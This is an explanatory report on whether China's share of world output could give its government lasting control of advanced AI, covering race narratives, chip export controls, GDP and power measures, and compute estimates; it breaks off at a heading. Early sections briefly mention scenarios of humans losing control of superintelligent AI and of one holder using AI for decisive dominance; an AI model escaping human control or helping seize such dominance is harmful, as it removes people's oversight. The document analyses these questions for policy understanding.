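# China's Share of World Power and Control over Advanced AI

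## The question and the ideas it depends on

One question in international politics is whether the countries that produce the most goods and technology will also decide what the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems do, and how long they will keep that control. Most writing on this question concerns the United States and China, whose companies lead in AI, with Europe as a third party. A second question, from ethics, is how much people making decisions now should care about the possibility that a future Chinese government will have such control, and with it some influence over the world's future.

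Advanced AI is AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at or above human level. Much of the literature calls it artificial general intelligence (AGI), but definitions differ on how capable a system must be. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define AGI as AI that performs most tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and reserve "artificial superintelligence" for systems far beyond that. They report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it is already here.

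Economic size has long shaped what governments can do abroad. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), adapted from a July 2026 book chapter, describes that pattern as now colliding with the rapid development of AI. Economic size matters for AI because the best models take capital, electricity and chips in amounts that few economies can supply. AI could also increase a country's power. Once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the country with the best systems could improve them faster than anyone else, and a small lead could grow into one that no rival can close. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this view the dominance doctrine and describe two others. In the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligent AI, whoever built it. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without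 upsetting the existing order between states.

China's share of world power is unusually important only if something like the dominance doctrine is true. A Chinese lead in AI would matter about as much as a lead in shipbuilding or solar panels if AI is just another industry. If AI escapes human control, it will matter little afterwards which country developed it.

### The chain from output to outcome

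An argument that China will decide the future because of its economic weight has several steps, and each can fail on its own. China's share of world output has to give it a share of the relevant technology. That technology has to give a Chinese government control of advanced AI, and that control has to last. For it to matter who wins, the result also has to be better or worse than what would have happened otherwise.

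A country can have a very large economy without owning the supply of advanced chips, which might give its owner control over AI the way a valley's only mill gives the miller control over flour. A farmer who grows a third of the valley's wheat earns a third of the wheat money but has no say over the flour, because the miller decides what to grind and for whom. The miller loses this power when a second mill opens. If both millers would grind the same flour, the bread is the same whichever of them has more power.

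The later steps fit into a rough formula:

```
weight = P(holds) × P(controls | holds) × P(lasts | controls) × D
```

P(holds) is the probability that a Chinese government becomes the dominant holder of advanced AI. P(controls | holds) is the probability that this gives it control over other countries, and P(lasts | controls) is the probability that such control lasts for a very long time. D is the difference in value between that future and the alternative, and it can be positive or negative. With invented values of 20, 30 and 30 percent, the three probabilities multiply to 1.8 percent, which may still matter a great deal if D is enormous. China's shares of output and technology are evidence only about P(holds), and a fifth of world output does not translate into a 20 percent chance of dominance. The formula also leaves out partial cases, such as a world in which the United States and China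 both hold advanced AI and neither can dictate to the other. These may well be more likely than the all-or-nothing cases.

In the formula, long-run influence is the degree to which the state of the world a century or more from now depends on what an actor does today or in the coming decades. Wealth, military strength and prestige can help produce it but don't guarantee it. A rich country may spend its whole income on its own comfort. The Soviet Union had one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals in 1985 but no longer existed at the end of 1991. Prestige depends on other people's opinions, which can change. By contrast, the United States was small and weakly armed when Americans wrote its constitution in 1787, yet that text still sets the powers of its presidents.

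The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a "singleton", a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) counts a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine as possible singletons. He allows that a singleton could contain as many independent people with separate aims as a liberal democracy does. So calling a world order a singleton doesn't by itself imply that it would be good or bad to live in.

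### Who "China", "the United States" and "Europe" are

The word "China" can mean at least four things, and writers switch between them. The first is the country, meaning the territory, factories, laboratories, power stations and companies that economic statistics measure. The second is the Chinese people, about 1.4 billion individuals who do not choose their national leaders in competitive elections and whose interests may differ from those of their leaders. The third is the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) under its present leadership, above all Xi Jinping. The party controls the state, and this arrangement is usually called the "party-state". The fourth is whatever government rules China in 2050 or 2100. Xi was born in 1953 and would turn 97 in 2050. His successors may keep his policies or lead a different kind of state.

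Which of these matters most depends on when advanced AI arrives. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could come within three to five years if the trends that many laboratory leaders count on continue. In that case, the relevant Chinese government is roughly the present one. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, gave even odds of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. If it took until then, the relevant leaders would be people whom hardly anyone outside China could name today, though estimates have moved a good deal earlier since the survey.

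"The United States" also covers several distinct actors. The American state, with its constitution, courts and armed forces, outlasts any administration, but a new administration can drop its predecessor's AI policy within months. Private companies build the leading models. Segal puts US private investment in AI at over $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He also describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk even while American forces were using its model Claude in operations in Iran.

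A statement that "America" or "China" would control AI can therefore cover several different cases. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, a RAND Corporation paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), describes four scenarios of control. Two are American. In one, private companies lead with little interference, and in the other, the federal government seizes the whole field after a scare. In the third, the "Chinese surprise", two companies and a research institute (Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence) make a breakthrough with ample government funding. In the fourth, governments and companies from many countries work in one consortium.

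"Europe" is the least precise of the three names. The European Union (EU) makes rules for a common market of 27 countries, but its members keep their own armies and most of their own tax revenue. The United Kingdom, which convened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023, left the EU in 2020. Segal places the EU among the "middle powers" that hope for an advantage in some part of the AI industry, such as chips, data centres, energy or talent, and he doubts this hope is realistic if costs keep rising.

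### Chips, export controls and the idea of a race

Compute is the processing capacity of the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so which models qualify changes every few months. Training and running these models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and Taiwan makes a large share of the most advanced ones. Governments can block shipments of chips far more easily than they can block the spread of ideas. Export controls are the US and allied rules that restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

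The idea that one power might use AI to dominate all others predates these rules. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to keep others from catching up. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* opened an online reading group's discussion of that chapter in October 2014. In the 2005 note, Bostrom mentions a state, an elite group or an individual as possible holders of such a lead, without singling out any country.

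Paul Triolo, who opposes the controls, traces their history in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). By 2018, AI safety researchers had begun to see compute as the way governments could control AI. Around 2021 and 2022, a general worry about misuse narrowed to a worry that China might misuse AI or reach AGI first. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, combined this worry with the idea of technological "choke points", and in October 2022 the administration issued its first sweeping controls on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. Those rules drew in Japan and the Netherlands, against their will according to Triolo. Later rules changed the performance thresholds and added many Chinese companies to the Entity List, a US register of restricted foreign buyers. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia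 had designed to comply with the earlier limits. A month later it withdrew a Biden-era rule on where AI chips may go. It has since allowed Nvidia's H200 into China under certain conditions.

Triolo attributes the controls in large part to think tanks and to donors from the effective altruism movement. He thinks the official grounds, which were largely military, are mistaken because the companies that build China's best models are civilian and have few or no links to the armed forces. Segal, by contrast, describes a comprehensive plan, a decade in the making, to get technologies such as AI to the People's Liberation Army faster. Both accounts can be true, since the military can end up using a civilian company's model.

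Politicians in both American parties came to describe AI development as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Biden's farewell address of January 2025, in which he said that America and not China must lead the world in developing AI, and a Senate hearing that May at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of winning against China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both defended racing on principle, arguing that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

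### Whether China is racing

Critics reply that a race needs two competitors trying to win. The best-known critic is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. In a 2026 book chapter, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China being locked in a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

He and Kristy Loke give the evidence in an essay for The Wire China. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, most of the influential policy advisers doubt that present methods will reach it soon, and there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They argue that Chinese policy aims at adoption instead. The government's AI+ initiative promotes the use of AI across the economy, as part of a move away from growth based on cheap exports. Beijing has also supported open models, which anyone may download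 and adapt. Its work on regulation includes an AI law in preparation, a safety association launched in February 2025, and a plan for global governance that Premier Li Qiang presented later that year. They say the race to AGI is real but is between American companies, which point to China when they lobby against regulation.

Others describe Chinese policy similarly. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption, and the integration of AI into cars, phones and robots, with less attention to AGI outside a few companies. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025) reports that Harry Krejsa, an audience member at a Washington panel, asked why the American lead in AI had not caused more trouble between the two countries. He reasoned that if Xi believed what American laboratories say about AI, he would find even a slender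 American lead nearly intolerable. AEI attributes the lack of trouble to Chinese policymakers caring far more about putting AI to use in the near term than about AGI.

The stronger claim, that the race is a fiction, rests on fewer independent sources than its citations suggest. Amadori and colleagues take it from Ó hÉigeartaigh, as do Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*. It also has serious opponents, including the historian Niall Ferguson, whose *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* presents adoption and AGI as parts of one programme, in which the state builds computing centres and funds research while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs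 into products. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports that China is funding several routes to AGI at once, and that a number of China's leading scientists think the most likely is "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. If they are right, some of the robots that Brookings classes as integration are also AGI research.

Part of this disagreement arises because "China" can mean several things, including its companies and its leadership. Jamestown's evidence includes a statement by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. That shows what the head of one company wants, or wants investors to hear, but it is weak evidence of what the Politburo wants. Official silence is not much better evidence for the other side, since a government with a secret programme would be silent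 too.

Behaviour is better evidence, although the shortage of chips makes it harder to interpret. A government that cannot get enough chips will stress efficiency and adoption whether or not it wants AGI. American Affairs suggests that the Chinese choice may be sincere, while Brookings attributes it to both necessity and policy. One episode helps a little to separate necessity from policy. When Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect its own chip industry. A government racing to be first would presumably have bought all it could get, but one preparing for a longer contest with its own supply might have limited imports. So the critics seem right that the party-state is not now making a crash effort to reach AGI before the Americans, though it still seems to care about leading in AI.

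China could gain control over advanced AI without racing for it. Chinese companies could develop it through ordinary commercial work, and the CCP, which Segal describes as firmly in command of the sector's direction, could then claim it. China's intentions could also change. Rendall and colleagues warn that a Chinese government that is not racing today may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

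## Shares of the world economy, and how far they measure power

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. China's is either the largest in the world or about two-thirds of America's, depending on how one converts yuan into dollars. The market exchange rate is the price at which the two currencies trade. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the rate at which the same goods would cost the same in both countries. Most things are cheaper in China, so its economy is much larger at PPP than at market rates. The World Bank (2026) notes that PPP weights also give emerging economies in general a greater share of world output.

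The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes the usual reference figures. Its October 2026 forecasts, reproduced in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), put the United States economy at $32.64 trillion at market exchange rates, a little over 25 percent of the world total, and China's at $21.55 trillion, about 17 percent. At purchasing power parity (PPP), China's economy is the larger of the two. DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* puts it at $41.2 trillion for 2025, compared with $30.8 trillion for the United States.

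For Europe, the most convenient comparison comes from Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues (2026), in *Global Justice Report*, a study by the World Inequality Lab in Paris:

| Share of world GDP, 2025 | Market exchange rates | PPP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | 15% |
| China | 17% | 20% |
| Europe | 22% | 17% |
| India | 4% | 8% |

Their American share at market rates is a couple of percentage points below the IMF's. Their "Europe" includes Britain, Switzerland and other countries outside the EU, so the EU's own share is several points lower than the table's. Even so, Europe as a whole has an economy comparable in size to those of the United States and China. According to SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026), the IMF expects the EU to grow more slowly than either, by 1.4 percent in both 2026 and 2027, against 2.3 percent for the United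 States and 4.5 and then 4 percent for China.

### What each measure is good for

DCReport's commentary argues that PPP is generally the far more useful measure, both for living standards and for economic power. That is right for anything a government buys at home. The Chinese army pays its soldiers in yuan at Chinese wages, so the exchange rate does not affect how many it can hire. Domestic engineers, construction and electricity are similar. But PPP is the wrong measure for anything a country has to buy abroad. A Chinese company that wants an Nvidia chip has to pay in dollars, and low prices within China do not help it do so.

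An AI programme in China gets its buildings, power and most of its staff domestically, but buys imported chips at world prices. A chip made in China falls somewhere in between, because the factory pays local wages but may need foreign machines. Market exchange rates probably matter more for AI than for most industries. The IMF finds that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to the Associated Press' *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026). Where export controls block the sale, neither GDP at market rates nor GDP at purchasing power parity is much use as a measure, because China cannot legally buy the chip at any price.

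Market exchange rates also move for reasons that have little to do with production. Globes' *IMF to rank Israel as world's 25th biggest economy* (2026) reports that Israel rose to 25th place in the IMF's dollar ranking partly because it grew faster than expected and partly because the shekel strengthened, which raises dollar GDP even if output doesn't change. At PPP, Israel ranked 50th.

### How economists project output decades ahead

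Nobody can forecast wars, crises or inventions forty years ahead, so long-run projections leave most of them out. They estimate potential output, meaning what an economy could produce with its workers and equipment in normal use. The ingredients are the ones that the Lowy Institute's *China's economic choices* (2019) lists: hours worked, the stock of machinery, buildings and roads, and the quality of both. Economists usually combine them in an equation like this one:

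```
growth of output = growth of productivity
                 + a × growth of capital
                 + (1 − a) × growth of labour
```

Here *a* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose *a* is 0.4, productivity grows by 1.5 percent a year and capital by 4 percent. If the workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year, output grows by 2.5 percent. If the workforce grows by half a percent instead, output grows by 3.4 percent. (These numbers are invented, but they are not absurd for China.)

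Labour is the easiest part to project, because everyone who will be 20 or older in 2045 was born by 2025. It is also where China's outlook is worst. In *China's Long-term Growth Prospect* (2023), AMRO, a research office that serves East Asian governments, expects ageing to cut the supply of labour because fewer people will be of working age and older people are less likely to work. It also cites the demographer Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues, who observed in 2006 that no country whose fertility had fallen below 1.5 children per woman had reversed the trend. The United States can make up some of its own shortfall if it admits immigrants.

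Productivity forecasts are mostly guesswork. Modellers usually assume convergence, in which a country far behind the leaders grows faster than they do by copying what they already do, and so narrows the gap. They also choose how quickly the gap narrows and whether it ever closes. Small differences in these assumptions compound over forty years into very large differences in GDP.

*China relative to the US*, a chart of PPP projections by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, shows Chinese output per worker rising from 46 percent of the American level in 2035 to 52 percent in 2050, while total Chinese output falls from 146 to 139 percent of American output. This is possible only because China's workforce shrinks relative to America's. Dividing one series by the other gives about 3.7 Chinese workers for every American worker in 2020, 3.2 in 2035 and 2.7 in 2050.

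### Why the projections differ

Chancel and colleagues project that China's economy will be twice the size of America's by 2035 at PPP, but this projection is not a forecast. The Lowy Institute's chart shows China's economy peaking at 146 percent of America's, a level it reaches in 2034 and holds until 2037. The two figures would be incompatible if both were forecasts.

Chancel and colleagues set out a plan for equality between countries and for keeping global warming below 2°C. In their benchmark scenario, income per head becomes equal everywhere by 2100. That requires poor regions to grow by 3 to 4 percent a year and rich ones by only 0 to 0.5 percent, with much shorter working hours. For the ratio of China's economy to that of the United States to rise from about 1.33 in 2025 to 2 in 2035, China would have to grow about 4 percentage points a year faster for a decade. The IMF expects a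 gap of 2.2 points in 2026 and 1.7 in 2027. Most of the additional gap in the plan comes from holding American growth near zero, which no American government has shown any interest in doing.

The plan's figures for 2100 are even less informative about the relative strength of economies. If everyone has the same income, each country's share of output equals its share of population. China gets about 7 percent, India 16 percent, and the United States and Europe about 5 percent each. The lab's alternative scenario, in which large inequalities between countries persist, gives China 12 percent and the United States and Europe less than 10 percent each. Both figures for China are far below its present 20 percent.

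The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes projections closer to ordinary forecasting. Its latest update (OECD, 2025) models 139 countries individually, extends the horizon from 2060 to 2100 and revises the treatment of productivity convergence. *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* (2025) presents six scenarios that differ in the speed and cost of the energy transition and the damage from climate change. According to a summary on the anonymous website Atelier Horizons, China's potential growth in the baseline falls below America's between 2040 and 2045 and below zero between 2070 and 2075, and China remains the largest economy until India passes it in the mid-2060s.

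The projected timing of China's slowdown has hardly changed since the previous decade, but projections of its economy's relative size have fallen. Bloomberg's *World Growth to Decelerate as China Cools, OECD Projection Shows* (2018) reported that American growth would overtake Chinese growth in 2040. The OECD then expected China's economy to be 77 percent larger than that of the United States in that year, whereas the Lowy Institute's chart puts it 45 percent larger. The Lowy Institute's *Revising down the rise of China*, the 2022 report behind the lower figures, attributes them to China's past population policies, dependence on investment and slowing productivity growth. The institute's later table, *GDP forecast 2035*, is slightly more favourable to China, putting its output at about 152 percent of America's in 2035. To reach that level, China would have to grow roughly 1.3 percentage points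 a year faster than the United States, which is less than its current lead and looks plausible.

The sources agree most closely on India's rise. Chancel and colleagues project that India's economy will pass China's around 2060, only a few years earlier than the OECD projects, though their methods are very different. Business Today's *India could surpass US, China to become world's largest economy* (2026) stresses that the OECD's scenarios are not predictions. But it also quotes the economist Bert Hofman, who thinks India's projected lead is so large that it is safe to say India will be the largest economy by the end of the century.

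No source shows a comparable recovery for Europe. Its share in the lab's benchmark falls from 17 percent at PPP to about 10 percent by the 2050s, almost exactly in step with America's. Outside that scenario, Europe's position relative to the United States is likely to worsen, since the EU is growing almost a percentage point a year more slowly. Over twenty years, that difference would shrink the EU's economy by about a sixth relative to America's.

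Even at its peak, China will probably not dominate the world economy as the United States and Europe once did. Chancel and colleagues estimate that the United States produced 35 to 40 percent of world output around 1950, and that Europe produced 40 to 45 percent in the first decade of the twentieth century. They consider it very unlikely that China will ever reach such a position. The lower projections support this conclusion even more strongly than their own do.

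### When China would pass the United States in dollars

Forecasts of when China's economy would overtake that of the United States have a good record at PPP and a poor one in dollars. *Unit 4 Macro* (Riley, 2012) summarised an OECD projection that China would move ahead at PPP within a few years, and it did. In 2003, Goldman Sachs forecast that China would move ahead in dollars in 2041. It brought the date forward to 2027 after several years of very fast Chinese growth, and in 2022 moved it back to about 2035. The Centre for Economics and Business Research, a London consultancy, gave 2028 in the 2020 edition of its forecasts and 2037 three years later.

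The Lowy Institute published two projections of China's GDP in dollars, in a report meant to revise expectations of China's rise downwards. Even the lower one had China passing the United States in 2030, and it put Chinese GDP at 88 percent of American GDP in 2026. The IMF's October figures put it at 66 percent, down from about 74 percent in 2021, when the projection started. China's real growth was faster than America's in every one of those years, although Zee News' *China is not catching up with America, It is falling further behind* (2026) takes the widening dollar gap as proof of its title. China lost ground in dollars because American prices rose much faster than Chinese ones and the yuan did not rise enough to make up for it.

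A simple formula gives the time to a crossing if the difference in growth stays constant:

```
years = ln(US GDP ÷ Chinese GDP) ÷ growth gap
```

The IMF's October figures put the ratio of US to Chinese GDP at 1.51, whose natural logarithm is about 0.415. Dividing that by a growth gap of 3.5 percentage points (0.035) gives about 12 years until the two economies are the same size. A gap of 2.5 points gives 17 years, and one of 1.5 points gives 28. The IMF's April estimates, quoted by Outlook Business (2026), were $32.38 trillion for the United States and $20.85 trillion for China, a ratio of 1.55. Using that ratio adds more than a year and a half to the 28-year estimate.

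The larger problem is that no serious projection has a constant gap in growth rates. If Chinese growth falls to the American rate in the early 2040s, whether China overtakes the United States depends on how much it gains before then. Suppose the gap starts at the 2.2 percentage points expected for 2026 and narrows steadily to zero in 2045, the late end of the OECD's range. It would average 1.1 points over 19 years, raising China's output from 66 percent of America's to about 81 percent. The ratio would then begin to fall, so China would never draw level. To do so by 2045 with a gap that narrows in the same way, China would need to start with a gap of about 4.4 points, twice the present one.

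This calculation leaves out prices and the exchange rate, and either can overwhelm it. What counts in dollars is real growth plus inflation plus any rise in the currency. Adding the IMF's forecasts for growth and consumer prices gives China about 5.5 percent in 2026 and the United States about 5.9 percent. At a fixed exchange rate, then, China would fall slightly further behind this year despite growing almost twice as fast. In 2027 China would gain about 0.3 points, and at that pace it would need well over a century to catch up. (Consumer prices are only a rough stand-in for the price index that statisticians use for GDP, but the difference in inflation is too large for that to matter much.)

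A rise in the yuan would instead shorten China's wait to draw level in dollars. With a growth gap of 2.5 points, a 20 percent rise tomorrow would cut the wait from 17 years to about 9, and a 10 percent fall would lengthen it to 21. In the path that peaks at 81 percent, China would draw level if the yuan rose about 23 percent beyond what inflation offsets. Such a rise is plausible, because prices in poorer countries tend to move towards those of rich countries as they develop, often partly through a stronger currency. Chancel and colleagues want an international monetary system that moves exchange rates to PPP, which would put China ahead in dollars at once because it is already ahead at PPP.

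China's GDP passing that of the United States in dollars would be a poor milestone for Chinese dominance. An exchange-rate decision by China's central bank could bring it about in the 2030s, and it might never happen even if Chinese factories go on producing far more than American ones.

### Whether output is power

Some institutions have a written rule that bases a member's power on its economic output. A member's votes in the IMF depend largely on the size of its economy, and Chancel and colleagues report that the American share of votes fell from about 35 percent in 1945 to 17 percent in 2025. Major IMF decisions require 85 percent of the votes, so the United States keeps a veto only as long as it has more than 15 percent. Even with this rule, vote shares change slowly because members have to agree to each redistribution. Most international politics has no such formula, so political scientists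 have had to invent their own formulas.

The most widely used measure of national power is the Composite Index of National Capability, which the Correlates of War project developed from the 1960s. It is the unweighted average of a country's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. In 2012 China's score was about 22 percent and the United States' about 14 percent. The Soviet Union also scored higher than the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s.

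Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, argued in 2018 that GDP and the composite index are both flawed because they measure what a country has without subtracting what it must spend just to keep going. A billion people produce a lot, but they also have to be fed, housed, policed and cared for in old age, and poor countries use more labour and materials for each unit of output. Only what remains is available for use abroad. Nobody publishes a figure for that remainder, so Beckley approximated it by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. He found that this measure predicted the winners of wars and disputes over the past two centuries more often than the older measures did.

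In 2024 China had 19.3 percent of world output at PPP and the United States 14.8 percent, so China produced about 130 percent as much. It also had about 4.1 times as many people. The comparison takes one line:

```
China ÷ US = (output ratio)² ÷ population ratio = 1.30² ÷ 4.1 ≈ 0.41
```

On Beckley's measure, China has about 41 percent of American power. The Lowy Institute's projections imply the same figure for 2025 and 57 percent for 2050, so China keeps gaining on this measure even after its total output starts to fall relative to America's. Because the formula squares output, the result is extremely sensitive to how output is measured. At market exchange rates, China's score drops to about 11 percent of America's. China would draw level when its economy was about twice the size of America's, since two is roughly the square root of the ratio of China's population to America's. Chancel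 and colleagues' plan would bring China's economy to that relative size in 2035.

### A test on nineteenth-century China

Beckley's favourite example is the Qing empire. China probably had the largest economy in the world in the early nineteenth century, yet Britain easily defeated it in the Opium Wars. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that in 1850 China's economy was still nearly four times the size of Britain's, while British income per head was nearly four times the Chinese level. Multiplying the size of each economy by its income per head therefore gives the two countries almost exactly the same score.

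Beckley's measure is much better than GDP, which puts China comfortably ahead, but it shows a clear British lead too late. Britain forced China to cede Hong Kong in 1842, fighting from the other side of the world, and British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860. On Maddison's figures, Britain scores about three times as high as China on Beckley's measure by 1870. The composite index, despite its faults, does rather well here. It puts Britain ahead in 1860, when its data on China begin, because iron, steel and energy make up a third of the score and Britain led the world in them.

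Neither measure predicts the outcome of the next war. In 1894 Japan attacked China, whose output was several times larger. China scored higher on the composite index and, using Maddison's estimates for 1890, more than twice as high on Beckley's measure. But Japan won within nine months. It had a modern navy and an army under a single command, whereas China had regional fleets, most of which stayed out of the fighting.

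The Korean War is an even more extreme case. In 1950 the American economy was about six times the size of China's, and the United States scored more than a hundred times as high on Beckley's measure. Chinese troops nevertheless pushed American-led forces out of North Korea that winter and then fought them to a stalemate. China was fighting on its own border for something its leaders thought vital, while the United States held back most of its resources, including its nuclear weapons. A country's resources limit what it can do, but how much of them it will use, and how well, depends on the particular conflict.

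### Objections to Beckley's measure

Multiplying output by income per head can give a very different result from subtracting costs. Suppose a country of 100 people who each produce 10 units a year peacefully absorbs a neighbour of 100 people who each produce 2. Its output rises from 1,000 to 1,200, but its income per head falls from 10 to 6, so its score falls from 10,000 to 7,200. If each person needs 1 unit to live on, however, its surplus rises from 900 to 1,000. By this measure the country has lost more than a quarter of its power, even though it has more to spend as it likes.

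In 2020, Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed deducting about three dollars a day per person from GDP to cover subsistence and calling the rest "surplus domestic product". This greatly lowers the figure for Qing China, because most of what its people produced went on keeping them alive. For China's 1.4 billion people today, the deduction comes to about $1.5 trillion, less than 4 percent of the country's output at PPP. After the same deduction for the United States, China's surplus is still about 130 percent of the American figure.

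China therefore has either 41 percent or 130 percent of American power, depending on what counts as a cost. Beckley could reply that three dollars a day buys food and shelter but no schools, hospitals, police or pensions, and that no modern government can stop paying for those. That is a fair point, and it will get stronger as China ages. But much of the spending he would treat as a burden also produces engineers and a functioning state. His figure is probably too low and the 130 percent figure too high, and the formulas give no way to tell where in between the answer is. Beckley's measure is good evidence that a country can have a large GDP and still be weak, but weaker evidence that China is now less than half as powerful as the United States.

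Broader indices are meant to avoid the problem by counting more things. The Lowy Institute's Asia Power Index combines economic and military resources with alliances, diplomacy, trade ties and cultural influence, and its forecast of GDP in 2035 is one of more than a hundred indicators. It ranks the United States first and China second, but the result depends on how its compilers chose to weight the indicators. Such an index is useful as an inventory of a country's assets, but it can't establish which of them matter.

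### How AI may change what counts

All these measures rest on the assumption that what made countries powerful in the past will continue to do so. *National Power After AI*, a CSET paper, questions that assumption. It objects to analyses that treat AI as a way to make aircraft, companies and countries about 10 percent faster or stronger, so that whoever adopts it first wins. Major inventions also change the value of existing assets. Railways, for example, benefited countries rich in the materials for steel. The Industrial Revolution made industrial capacity and access to certain resources central to national power, which they had not been before.

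CSET calls this an evolutionary view. A technology that spreads widely is like a change in the environment that makes some traits useful that had been harmless or even a handicap, and others useless. China's decline after 1820 fits this view well. China could become weak without a collapse in its output, because what Britain had in abundance had come to matter more than what China had.

The paper's main example for AI is data. Algorithms that need a lot of it may favour authoritarian states, which already collect records on their own people with little regard for their rights. This argument may hold for facial recognition and policing, but it seems less convincing for the large models that now dominate the field, because developers train them mainly on text and code available in many countries.

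Labour is the more important case. CSET expects that the gradual replacement of human mental work by machines could eventually have effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In the growth equation, labour means people, and China's prospects decline because it will have fewer of them. If AI systems could do most intellectual work, a country could add to its workforce by installing chips and generating electricity. If China could get the chips, its ageing population would hold it back much less than the OECD and the Lowy Institute expect. India would lose much of the advantage it gets from a growing population, and the United States could do without many of the immigrants its projected growth partly relies on. Projections to 2060 are therefore most useful if advanced AI arrives late or never.

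## Computing power, chips and models: how far apart the United States and China are

How much intellectual work China could hand over to machines depends first on how many chips it can get. Building a frontier model also requires electricity, money and skilled researchers, and China has plenty of some of these. It has a severe shortage of good chips, but its best models are only about half a year behind the best American ones.

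### How much compute each side has

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated that China has access to 4.6 million H100 equivalents and will have 8.8 million by the end of 2027. According to ServerNews, a Russian trade publication, the total includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips, and capacity that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds. US-designed chips account for about 65 percent of the 2027 figure. IFP expects rented capacity to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, much faster than the rest.

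Nobody can measure the computing power China rents well, because cloud companies don't publish the figures. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. IFP's figure for rented computing power is near the bottom of that range, so its total for China could be much too low.

Other estimates are lower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 2.8 million by adding up the work that Chinese AI systems do. A day earlier, a colleague of its author had estimated 2.7 million by counting chips. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later estimate's author knew the earlier figure and admits that he guessed a lot.

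The Chinese government publishes its own count of computing power in exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second). 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, gives 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year. An H100 does about a thousandth of an exaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. If Chinese officials also count 16-bit operations, their total is about 2.6 million H100 equivalents, compared with IFP's figure of 3.6 million without the rented capacity.

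Smuggling could explain a good part of the difference, since owners of smuggled chips have little reason to report them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. The official count for the same date, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, converts to about 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

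Supercomputer rankings are no use for comparing the two countries' computing power. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that China's official total is more than 6,000 times what the Top500 list shows for the country, but adds that the two figures are not directly comparable.

The United States has no official count of its computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch's data to attribute about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022 to the main American cloud companies. That is about three and a half times IFP's figure for China, but the same IFP study is best known for a ratio of 16 to 1. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes that ratio as a comparison between the top American laboratories and the Chinese ones, including the computing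 power the Chinese ones rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* applies it to the two countries as a whole, which can't be right if the other figures are even roughly correct.

### Why Huawei cannot fill the gap

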